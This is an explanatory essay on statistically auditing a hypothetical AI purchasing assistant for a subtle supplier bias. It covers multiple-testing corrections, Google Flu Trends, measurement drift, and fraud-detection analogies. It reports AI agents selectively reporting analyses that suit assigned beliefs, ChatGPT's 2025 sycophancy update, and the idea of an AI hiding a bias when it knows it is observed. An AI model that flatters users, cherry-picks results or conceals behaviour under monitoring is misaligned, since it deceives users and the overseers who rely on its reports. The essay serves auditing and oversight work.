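A Bonferroni threshold for 85 tests is about 3.4, so the bias would usually trigger an alarm at the sector level and almost never at the levels below. A tree scan's threshold would be somewhat lower because the branches overlap.

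The order of the levels affects what the tree can detect. If version 4 were biased in every sector, this tree would split the bias across 16 twigs, and no branch would have an expected surplus of more than twice the noise. The auditor would need a second tree with versions at the top, and a false-alarm rate that covers both trees. Researchers have used trees of causes before. *Using tree-based scan statistics to assess vaccines for possible associations* describes a search through a hierarchy of vaccines for links to one illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* describes how New York City's health department searches the family trees of viruses and bacteria. An auditor could similarly group AI models by the base model they came from.

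A tree scan controls false alarms from chance, but it can't correct a poor comparison. *Tree-based data mining for safety assessment of first COVID-19 booster doses* (Yih, Fireman, Maro and colleagues, 2023) scanned for harms after boosters and found a cluster of COVID-19 itself in the first ten days. People caught the disease more often in those days than later because the boosters had not started to work yet, not because the boosters caused it. A new model version is also difficult to scan because it has no past record from which to calculate the expected counts.

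### Analyses that nobody reports

All these corrections require the auditor to know how many tests were run. But analysts rarely report every analysis they try.

Suppose an auditor considers three definitions of a balanced order, three minimum order sizes, four time periods and three measures of A's success. That gives 108 possible analyses, all defensible. If the analyses were independent and the assistant unbiased, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is over 99%. The analyses overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5%. A provider who wanted to clear a biased assistant could search the same 108 analyses for one with no significant result.

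AI makes this kind of search cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each AI agent one of two opposing beliefs about a disputed question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Nobody told the agents to reach a particular conclusion. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models to the same data and chose one to report, at a cost of about $1.68.

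The agents' reports tended to agree with their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The agents tried different kinds of models, then favoured results that suited their assigned belief when choosing what to report.

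Reviewers were unlikely to notice. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and at least two of three human experts agreed for 78% of the sample they read.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a less worrying result. Agents assigned an anti-immigration belief changed their methods, but their average estimates and final verdicts stayed the same. This may differ from Miao and colleagues' result because their agents had to choose one result out of 100. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that independent runs on the same data often reach opposite verdicts, so a single AI-written analysis is weak evidence even when the agent has no assigned belief.

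The auditor may also use a language model to decide which orders are balanced, and must then choose a model and prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) finds that someone who chooses these deliberately can make almost any result look significant.

### Commitments and fresh data

With **preregistration**, the auditor publishes the outcomes, definitions and thresholds before seeing the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this protects against selection only if the data don't exist yet. Otherwise, someone could label old orders with ten different models, keep the best result and then "preregister" it. The paper proposes committing to an analysis that uses the next model to be released. For the purchasing audit, a simpler option is to register the plan this quarter and apply it to next quarter's orders.

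**Held-out data** let the auditor explore one part of the records and test any suspected effects in another. If the auditor tests each of the 115 alarms from the uncorrected search on another 19,600 decisions, and keeps only those that are significant again in the same direction, about 13 true alarms and 2 or 3 false ones will remain. Applying Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to all the data at once, with a false discovery rate of 10%, would find about 15 of the 20 effects with fewer false alarms. But the second set of data also corrects for analyses the auditor tried and did not report, which the procedure would not do.

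The held-out orders should come from different firms and different months. If the auditor splits one month's orders at random, a rumour about supplier B will affect both halves, and the held-out half will appear to confirm the false alarm.

A second source of data is most useful when the first has already been used to pick one place to look. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that a repeat test at a stated location needs little or no correction for the look-elsewhere effect. The 2016 collider data could quickly settle whether the 750 GeV excess was real because physicists knew where to look.

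When none of this is possible, the auditor can at least show how unusual the reported analysis is. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. They estimate it by having AI agents run and record many analyses. In the human study of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. But the measure depends on which analyses the agents consider plausible, so a shared blind spot among the agents could make a sound analysis look extreme.

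### What a miss costs

With 19,600 decisions per outcome, the strict Bonferroni correction misses more than 18 of the 20 real effects. An AI system that causes many small harms could therefore look nearly harmless to an auditor who insists on almost no false alarms. Benjamini and Hochberg note that some statisticians would rather not correct at all.

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Grosso and colleagues explain that physicists require five standard deviations partly because a false discovery can misdirect a field's research. They recommend a looser standard for screening, where an alarm only leads to a targeted search in new data.

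In the example, moving from Bonferroni to a false discovery rate of 50% finds about 8 more real effects and requires 18 more investigations, or roughly 2 per additional effect. Dropping the correction finds another 6 effects but requires 95 more investigations, or about 16 per additional effect. If finding one more effect is worth 5 investigations, the 50% rule is the best of the four in the table. If it is worth 20, the auditor should use no correction and investigate all 115 alarms.

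Nobody knows in advance how many outcomes are affected, so these ratios are only a guide. They suggest that a 5% false discovery rate is too strict for a first screen of AI purchasing decisions, where investigating an alarm may take a few hours of tests with the suppliers' names swapped. Treating all 115 alarms as grounds for withdrawing the assistant, however, would be far too loose a standard.

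## What happens when the measurements themselves change?

Even after every correction for chance, an alarm can be false if the method of counting changed while the outcome stayed the same. The best-documented example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated US influenza levels from people's Google searches.

### How Google counted flu

Every week the CDC publishes the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, but the figures come out one to two weeks late. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) tried to estimate them within about a day.

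They took the 50 million most common search queries and compared each one with the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 in nine regions. This meant fitting 450 million models. They ranked the queries by how closely they followed doctor visits, then tried combining different numbers of them from the top of the list. The best fit came from the top 45. The final model was:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q)

P is the share of visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The model assumes that β₀ and β₁, which link searching to illness, stay the same from year to year.

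The estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures over 42 weeks of data the team had held back. But those weeks covered only one more ordinary winter, so they could not show what would happen if people began to search differently. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic or the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert.

Google Flu Trends first failed in spring 2009, when swine flu reached the United States and the service registered only about 3% of the extra illness, according to Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Google rebuilt the model that September with about 160 search queries. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, report that the correlation for the first wave was 0.29 with the old model and 0.95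 with the new one, although Google had used data from that wave to build the new model.

The new model then erred in the other direction. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In one week of January 2013 it put flu-like illness at 10.56% of visits, when the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Olson and colleagues calculate that it overstated that season's extra illness by a factor of 2.7. It still accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation in the official figures, because correlation ignores scale and a measure can be double the official figure while correlating closely with it.

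### Why it went wrong

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the finished model's correlation of 0.90. With 50 million candidate queries, some will match any curve by luck, but if the queries had been pure noise, the best of them would have reached a correlation of only about 0.45 over 128 independent weeks.

Seasonal queries were a greater danger, because the data covered only four winters. "Oscar nominations" ranked 81st, and searches about high school basketball also reached the top 100. Neither made the final 45, all of which concerned flu, its complications or related illnesses and remedies. Still, nearly half of the original model's search volume concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and Cook and colleagues found that people searched for these less than expected during the pandemic. A model built on what people search for in winter could easily miss an outbreak in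 spring, but this doesn't explain two years of estimates that were too high.

Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google argue in *Google Disease Trends* that the model erred in the 2012–13 season because heavy news coverage led worried people to search for flu. Their software removed sudden spikes, which usually lasted three to seven days, but not a surge that lasted all season. They had seen publicity affect searches before. When the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries in 2008, traffic on that query rose immediately.

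Lazer and colleagues doubt that news was the main cause. Coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 was probably at least as heavy, yet the model did relatively well then. The estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the coverage that Google blamed.

"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that changes to Google's search engine may have caused Google Flu Trends to overestimate flu. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could lead more people to enter flu queries without any increase in flu. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial, and outsiders couldn't test the idea because Google never published the list of queries that Flu Trends used.

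Copeland and colleagues calculated that refitting the same model with data up to 2012 would have lowered the January estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%. A method that gave each query its own weight would have lowered it further, to 5.82%. So roughly 40% of the error that week came from an outdated fit and another 40% from combining the queries. The calculation can't show whether news or search suggestions had made the old fit wrong. The engineers also chose the new method after seeing the season's results. When they put a revised model into use, its estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks.

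### The value left in the searches

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's flu estimates with a simple rule that predicts this week's figure will equal the latest official one. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google by 0.38. This comparison slightly favors the rule because the CDC revises its figures for weeks after publication. With the figures as first released, the average errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google.

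The searches did contain useful information, though. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, combined Google's estimates with the latest official figures. The combined estimates had a mean squared error 44% lower than Google's overall and 80% lower in 2012–13, and were more accurate than the CDC's first releases. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combined individual queries with official figures and refitted the model using only the latest two years of data. Their root mean square error was 39% smaller than that of repeating last week's figure, while Google's was more than twice that baseline. They still expected that a sudden change to the search engine would harm their estimates until the model adjusted.

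An indirect measure can therefore work well as long as somebody keeps collecting a direct measure that is independent of it. Yang and colleagues, for example, corrected their search data against doctor visits. Correcting a metric against its own recent past would hide a slow drift, as the moving baseline described earlier would.

### One redrawn category

An AI system's model, interface, users and reporting tools often change at the same time. Suppose a provider releases a new chatbot version together with a one-click complaint button, and complaints rise from 40 to 60 per million conversations. The increase may be due to a worse model or to an easier way to complain. The provider could find out which by giving some users, chosen at random, the new model with the old complaint form.

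A change in the purchasing records can do similar damage unnoticed. Suppose the firms' software classifies orders as balanced by comparing the suppliers' average price and delivery record within each product category. An update redraws the categories, and nobody tells the auditor. There are still 2,500 "balanced" orders a week, but 250 of the old ones have been replaced by others in which one supplier has a small real advantage that the new averages hide.

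| Assistant | Newly counted orders | A's share before | A's share after | What the CUSUM chart shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | A wins 60% | 50% | 51% | A false alarm after about ten weeks |
| Biased by 1 point | A wins 41% | 51% | 50% | An apparent end to the bias |

In the unbiased case, the chart would correctly place the shift in the week of the update. If the provider released a new model version that same week, and the auditor had noted only that release, the auditor would attribute the shift to the model.

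### When the system can move the metric

Some metrics change because the AI system influences the people who supply them. Suppose managers overrule the assistant at random in 10% of balanced orders, and the rate falls to 5% when a new version explains its choices more persuasively. A's share of the final orders would rise from 50.8% to 50.9%, because fewer reversals would offset the assistant's bias. A firm that treats overruled recommendations as mistakes would nevertheless conclude that the assistant had improved.

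A problem of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so training on their ratings can reward agreement. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

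Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. A small group of users also tried the new version in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions in real use, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to trust the users' response.

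OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

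A larger A/B test would probably have made the mistake look even safer. The test relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the problem, so adding users would have measured more precisely how much people enjoyed being agreed with. The expert testers helped because they judged the answers by a different standard. OpenAI now says it will block a launch based on such judgments even when A/B results look good. It has not published the size of the shift, but the change was big enough for people to notice within days. Detecting a change too slight for testers to notice would have required a dedicated test.

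### AI inside the instruments

Researchers studying how AI affects public opinion usually rely on surveys, and some respondents now use AI to answer them. Suppose half the public supports a policy, while AI-written answers support it 75% of the time. If the share of AI-written answers rises from zero to 4%, measured support rises by 1 point even though nobody has changed their mind. This increase is as large as the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion in Kalla's experiment.

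Estimates of the share of survey participants who use language models vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. They judged that fewer than 10% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific had used a language model for a written answer, compared with more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These figures are educated guesses, because nobody knew for certain who had used AI, and they include people who only used it to tidy their grammar.

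A study funded by Prolific found much less. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. It was mainly looking for software that completes a whole survey, which may explain part of the gap. Its detector had made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But by the rule of three, its false-positive rate could be as high as 2.4%, so people could have completed all the surveys it flagged from the 12 companies.

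Detecting AI is also getting harder. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. According to the survey company CloudResearch, it passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up separate risks, though two of these researchers have had ties to Prolific. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily catch simple uses of AI but do little better than guessing against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Their own method, which looks for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, did considerably better.

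So contamination on well-run platforms was probably low when these studies collected their data, but even a little could look like a small shift in opinion. When tracking a trend, stable contamination would matter less than contamination that grows from year to year.

AI can also distort records after people have supplied them. The counts of scheming posts and disempowering Claude conversations described earlier both used language models to classify text. If a research team replaced its classifier halfway through such a study, the trend could change on that date even if behaviour had not.

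AI screening can also distort complaint data. Suppose suppliers A and B each send 200 complaints a month, and an AI system closes those it classifies as baseless. If it closes 20% of A's and 30% of B's, investigators will see 160 complaints from A and 140 from B, and may conclude that A has more reason to complain. If the system is built on the same model as the purchasing assistant, it might well have the same bias toward A.

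### Keeping the measure steady

An auditor can store a fixed set of balanced cases and run it on every new version of the assistant, so that redrawn categories can't affect the result. A second fixed set, made of old records, can test the software that classifies orders or complaints. If a new version of that software labels the same 10,000 records differently, the change must come from the software. Fixed sets go out of date and can leak into a model's training data, so the auditor should keep some cases secret and add new ones while still running the old ones.

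The same overlap helps with any change of method. If the auditor knows the product categories are about to change, they can classify one week's orders under both systems. In the earlier example, this measures the 1-point shift with a standard error of about 0.44 points, because 90% of the orders are the same in both counts. Comparing one week before the change with one week after gives a standard error of 1.4 points. Matching the precision of the overlap would take about ten weeks on each side.

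Overlap requires advance notice. Later investigators also need an accurate log of every change to the model, its instructions, the categories, the complaint form and the classifying software. For example, Lazer and colleagues found that a file of flu estimates labelled as the 2009 model actually came from the 2008 model, which they could confirm only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy of Google's page. OpenAI admits that it didn't announce the April update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

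People checking random samples can find errors that are missing from the logs. Suppose a person and the software disagree about which supplier won the order in 5% of records. Each check compares two readings of the same record, so the variance per record is about 0.05 instead of 0.25. By the usual formula, about 3,900 checks are enough to detect a net error of 1 percentage point in A's favour, a fifth of the 19,600 orders needed to detect a bias of that size. The checkers should not see the software's answer first, and they have to do the work themselves. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models when asked to summarise text.

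Finally, the auditor can use a *negative control*, an outcome or group that the suspected cause can't affect. Google could have tracked searches for sprained ankle treatment. If these had also risen after the search engine began suggesting related terms, flu would have been an unlikely explanation. For the purchasing assistant, the control could be balanced orders that people placed before it launched, reclassified under the current categories. If A's share of those old orders also rises from 50% to 51%, the new categories caused the increase. This works only if the old orders contain a similar mix of products to the current ones. If firms used to buy mostly ink and now buy mostly paper, a change to the paper category would barely affect the old orders, and the auditor would wrongly blame the assistant.

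## How can a directional bias be told from ordinary bugs?

Even if the auditor has ruled out chance and changes in the records as explanations for supplier A's surplus, an ordinary bug is still a likely cause. Software has many faults, and their effects on totals can look like a slight preference or a slow decline.

### Several faults, one apparent decline

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three bugs the company found. One misdirected requests, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted the output on some servers. The third came from a compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for a chip. The bugs produced different symptoms at different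 rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause.

When Claude's output quality dropped, some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately limiting its models or had quietly changed them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic denied this in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Its evaluations had missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that privacy controls also kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed.

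Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In force | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
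| An instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Only the first two faults overlapped, but at least one of the three was present on all but five days between 4 March and 20 April. Anyone looking at total complaints would have seen one long, uneven decline in quality. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the faults at first.

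A later, broader set of evaluations included one where the instruction to keep text short caused a 3% drop. If that means 3 percentage points on a test where the model normally solves half the tasks, detecting it would take about 4,400 tasks with the instruction and 4,400 without. Using the same tasks with and without the instruction would reduce the number needed.

An analyst who knows which traffic a change affected can find the fault much faster. Suppose 5% of sessions go idle for an hour, and a bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 20% to 40%. The overall failure rate rises by only 1 percentage point, and detecting that takes about 26,000 sessions each from before and after the change. Among idle sessions alone, about 80 from each period are enough. A fault confined so clearly to one kind of session probably came from one specific change, but this doesn't show why somebody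 made the change.

### Error and fraud

Financial auditors routinely have to tell honest mistakes from deliberate misstatements. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) distinguishes fraud from error by whether the underlying action was intentional, regardless of the size of the misstatement. Fraud also involves deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. Auditors may identify or suspect fraud in this sense, but they don't decide whether it has legally occurred.

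The standard, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, warns that procedures that are effective at finding errors may not be effective at finding fraud. A manager who wants to deceive an auditor can alter records or override the checks that would catch other employees. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) similarly cautions auditors against concentrating on the risk of error and overlooking fraud.

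Auditors also have to keep track of small errors. The US standard is *AS 2810*, from the PCAOB, the regulator that oversees the auditors of public companies. Britain's equivalent is the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025). Both require auditors to collect every misstatement they find unless it is "clearly trivial", meaning inconsequential even when added to others like it.

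At the end, the auditor asks whether the uncorrected misstatements are *material*, which roughly means large or important enough to change a reasonable investor's view of the company. If the threshold is $1 million, 40 errors of $30,000 that all raise profit are material together, though each is far below the threshold. If half of them lower profit, the net effect is zero. The British standard allows some offsetting within the same account, but only after the auditor considers what other errors might remain undetected. An overstatement of revenue that is material by itself still counts, even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged.

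Under the PCAOB standard, even a small misstatement may be material if it is deliberate, because of what it implies about the people who made it. If senior managers were involved, the auditor has to reconsider how far to trust the rest of the accounts. Similarly, a hidden 1-point preference for supplier A might cost firms very little, but it would give them good reason to worry about the AI assistant's other decisions.

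The rule most relevant to the purchasing assistant concerns estimates. Companies have to estimate many of the figures in their accounts, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Suppose a company values ten assets at $10.3 million each, when the evidence best supports $10 million but anything from $9.5 million to $10.5 million is reasonable. None of the ten figures is a misstatement, but together they put the company's assets $3 million above the total the evidence best supports. The auditor must then consider whether management is biased.

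If the estimates erred independently and were equally likely to be too high or too low, all ten would err in the same direction by chance at about one company in 512. But the estimates may share an assumption. An honest but optimistic forecast of economic growth could raise all ten, just as one bug in the assistant could shift thousands of orders toward A.

### Testing the direction of errors

The simplest test is to check whether errors offset each other or accumulate in one supplier's favor. The auditor should look at orders where one supplier was plainly better, because neither choice is an error when an order is balanced. Suppose there are 100,000 of these orders, split evenly between those where A was better and those where B was, and the assistant gets 1,000 wrong. A fault with no direction would give each supplier about 500 orders it didn't deserve. If A gets 600 and B gets 400, A's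 total is more than six standard deviations above the expected 500.

The auditor also has to check how many opportunities there were for each kind of error. If B was the better supplier in 60,000 orders and A in 40,000, an assistant that gets 1% of each wrong would produce the same 600 and 400 errors with no bias. The error rates are therefore more informative than the counts.

Asking who benefits also helps, although with only two suppliers any bias must benefit one of them. The answer is more informative if the auditor names the expected beneficiary before looking at the data. Suppose the assistant's provider earns a commission from one of the five suppliers in each of four product categories. If accidental biases favoured suppliers at random, the commission-paying supplier would be the favourite in all four categories only once in 625 cases. Even that result could be accidental, because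 the commission-paying suppliers might also be the best-known brands and appear most often in the model's training data.

Errors that stop just short of a limit deserve attention. The PCAOB standard lists misstatements that turn a loss into a profit, keep a company within the terms of a loan or increase managers' pay. It also notes that a company with a system for calculating an immaterial misstatement may have a motive for making one. Suppose firms review any order in which the assistant chooses a supplier that costs over 2% more than its rival. If prices vary smoothly, the assistant should choose supplier A about as often when A costs 1.9% more as when it costs 2.1% more. If it chose A 280 times just below the limit and 120 times just above it, the difference would be far too large for chance. But A's sales staff may have learned about the limit and priced their offers to stay under it.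 The auditor can check this by counting all of A's offers near the limit, including those the assistant rejected.

A bias that shrinks under observation may be one that a person or an AI system is trying to hide. The international fraud standard requires auditors to vary their checks unpredictably, since people who know the usual procedures are better able to conceal fraud. To test the purchasing assistant, the auditor could attach a note to a random half of the balanced orders saying that a person will review them, and a neutral note of the same length to the rest. If A's share is 50% with the review note and 51% with the neutral one, detecting the difference takes about 39,000 orders in each group.

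Ordinary bugs can also disappear when engineers test for them. In the Claude Code case, an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the idle-session bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the version that customers used. If engineers had seen the bug disappear whenever they looked for it, they could easily have suspected concealment.

Finally, the auditor can check whether the bias persists after a correction. If the assistant lists suppliers alphabetically and the bias disappears when the provider shuffles the list, the order was probably the cause. If the bias then returns by another route, such as inflated quality scores for A, a listing fault is no longer enough to explain it, but a learned preference for A might be.

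A provider's choice of which faults to correct is also evidence about the provider. The PCAOB standard treats selective correction as a form of management bias. Suppose an audit finds 20 faults, ten that favour A and ten that favour B, and the provider fixes nine that favour B and two that favour A. If it had picked 11 faults at random, the chance of a split at least this favourable to A would be about 0.3%. The provider might be protecting A, or A might complain more persistently than B.

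### Executives with lucky dates

Forensic economists have used similar tests to uncover misconduct that no single transaction revealed. One of the best examples is the *backdating* of stock options, which give executives the right to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. That price is usually the share price on the day the company grants the option. To backdate an option, a board records an earlier grant date, when the share price was lower. If the price was $90 on the recorded date and $100 on the actual one, an executive with options on 100,000 shares gains $1 million on paper.

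A single grant on a day with a low share price proves nothing, because some grants will fall on such days by luck. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) describes how researchers found the pattern in averages. In 1997 Yermack reported that, across 620 grants to chief executives, the companies' shares rose on average by over 2% more than expected in the 50 trading days after the grant. Yermack thought executives were arranging to receive options just before good news. Other researchers suggested that executives were choosing when to release the news.

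In 2005 Lie examined 5,977 stock option grants and found that share prices fell abnormally before the grants and rose afterwards. Even the part of the price movement that came from the wider market followed this pattern. Executives may know when their own company will announce good results, but few can predict the whole stock market. Lie concluded that someone must have chosen at least some of the grant dates with hindsight, unless the executives could predict the market.

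A change in the law allowed a stronger test. Before 29 August 2002, executives could often wait until after the end of the financial year to report a grant. From that date they had two business days, which left little time to look back for a low price. If executives were only timing grants or news, the deadline should have made little difference. Heron and Lie compared grants at large companies before and after the change, leaving out those that seemed to follow a fixed annual schedule:

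| Average abnormal return | January 2000 to August 2002 (1,647 grants) | August 2002 to November 2004 (about 1,578 grants) |
|---|---|---|
| From 30 trading days before the grant to the grant date | −5.61% | −1.03% |
| On the day after the grant | +1.26% | +0.27% |
| Over the 30 trading days after the grant | +3.67% | +0.99% |

Most of the pattern disappeared. A wider sample, which included smaller companies, covered 3,735 grants under the new rule, and executives reported 21% of them after the deadline. Heron and Lie found no significant abnormal returns around grants that executives reported within one day. The pattern appeared for grants reported after two or three days and was strongest for those reported even later.

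Comparing reporting delays helps to separate the effect of the new rule from that of closer scrutiny by investors after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Scrutiny could have weakened the pattern without any new rule, but it wouldn't by itself explain why, in the same period, the pattern depended on how late the executive reported. The comparison is limited because executives chose when to file, and those who filed promptly may have been more honest in other ways and less inclined to time grants or news. Also, among grants reported after two days, shares still rose abnormally on the third day, which backdating doesn't explain because it was too late to backdate by then.

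The averages could show that hindsight had influenced many dates, but not who had cheated at a particular company. Finding that out took an investigation of individual records, as in the Shipman case. Investigators at the software company Mercury Interactive identified 49 instances of backdated grants. The SEC alleged that an administrator at Peregrine Systems had looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings for the lowest share price, and that the company had understated its expenses by about $90 million as a result.

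An auditor of the purchasing assistant can borrow the design by removing something the suspected mechanism depends on. If the model favors A's name, hiding the suppliers' names in a random half of balanced orders should remove the bias from that half. If the bias remains, the auditor should look at the order of the list or the format of A's offers instead.

### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. This kept the *spread*, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, at 25 cents or more for those stocks. Dealers earn money from the spread, so investors were probably paying more than they would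 in a more competitive market.

A missing outcome can be much easier to detect than a small shift in a common one. If half of all quotes should be in odd eighths, the chance that 20 independent quotes include none is about one in a million. Real quotes aren't independent, because dealers watch each other's, but chance still can't plausibly explain a near-total absence across thousands of quotes. Christie and Schultz also found that trading activity and other usual influences on spreads didn't explain the absence.

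Newspapers reported on 26 and 27 May 1994 that Nasdaq dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes. Dealers in Amgen and some other stocks stopped avoiding them on 27 May, and dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Individual dealers' quotes, available for Apple and Microsoft, show that virtually all the dealers in those stocks switched in unison. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) covers 67 stocks whose dealers began to use odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The switch was often complete within a day and came with large changes in spreads.

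Observation can also have the opposite effect. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that dealers kept spreads wide by harassing or refusing to trade with anyone who undercut them, which they could do because quotes carried the dealer's name. They predicted that dealers would use odd price steps more when they could quote anonymously, and the data supported this. Attention from newspapers seems to have narrowed spreads, while attention from rival dealers helped to keep them wide, so anyone who tests an AI system under observation should consider who the system might take the observer to be.

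The evidence of collusion didn't convince everyone. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* offers an explanation based on *preference trading*, in which brokers send orders to chosen dealers whether or not those dealers were already quoting the best price, so a dealer gains little by offering a better one. The paper finds that each stock's economic characteristics explain which price fractions dealers used, and that the pattern was stable over time. This explanation doesn't easily account for the sudden change in May 1994, since the economics of trading Apple shares didn't change so suddenly. But innocent dealers might also have changed their habits after newspapers linked those habits to collusion.

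Christie and colleagues claimed only that they could not reject the hypothesis that dealers had *implicitly* colluded. Dealers can follow a custom that benefits them all without agreeing to it, and price data alone may look the same whether or not they agreed. Pricing algorithms raise the same difficulty.

### What first digits can show

Auditors sometimes look for invented figures with *Benford's law*, a pattern in the first digits of numbers. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, the first digit is d with probability:

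P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of the numbers start with 1, 17.6% with 2, and only 4.6% with 9. This pattern appears, for example, when a company's sales grow at a steady percentage rate. Sales have to double to get from $1 million to $2 million, but need to grow by only about 11% to get from $9 million to $10 million, so the sales figure starts with a 1 for much longer than it starts with a 9. People who make up numbers often spread the first digits too evenly.

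Suppose an auditor checks 5,000 invoices and finds 300 that start with a 9. Benford's law predicts about 229, and the excess is nearly five standard deviations. Someone may have invented the invoices, but staff may also have split large purchases to stay below a $10,000 approval limit, or a popular product may cost $950. The law doesn't apply to many kinds of data, including telephone numbers, adults' heights and prices within a narrow range. In very large datasets, even a harmless departure will be statistically significant. With a million invoices, a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points in the share that start with a 1 would exceed two standard errors.

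Benford's law would be almost useless for finding the purchasing assistant's bias. A and B charge similar prices for balanced orders, so moving an order from one to the other rarely changes the first digit of the invoice amount. A competent forger could also generate amounts that fit Benford's law.

### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

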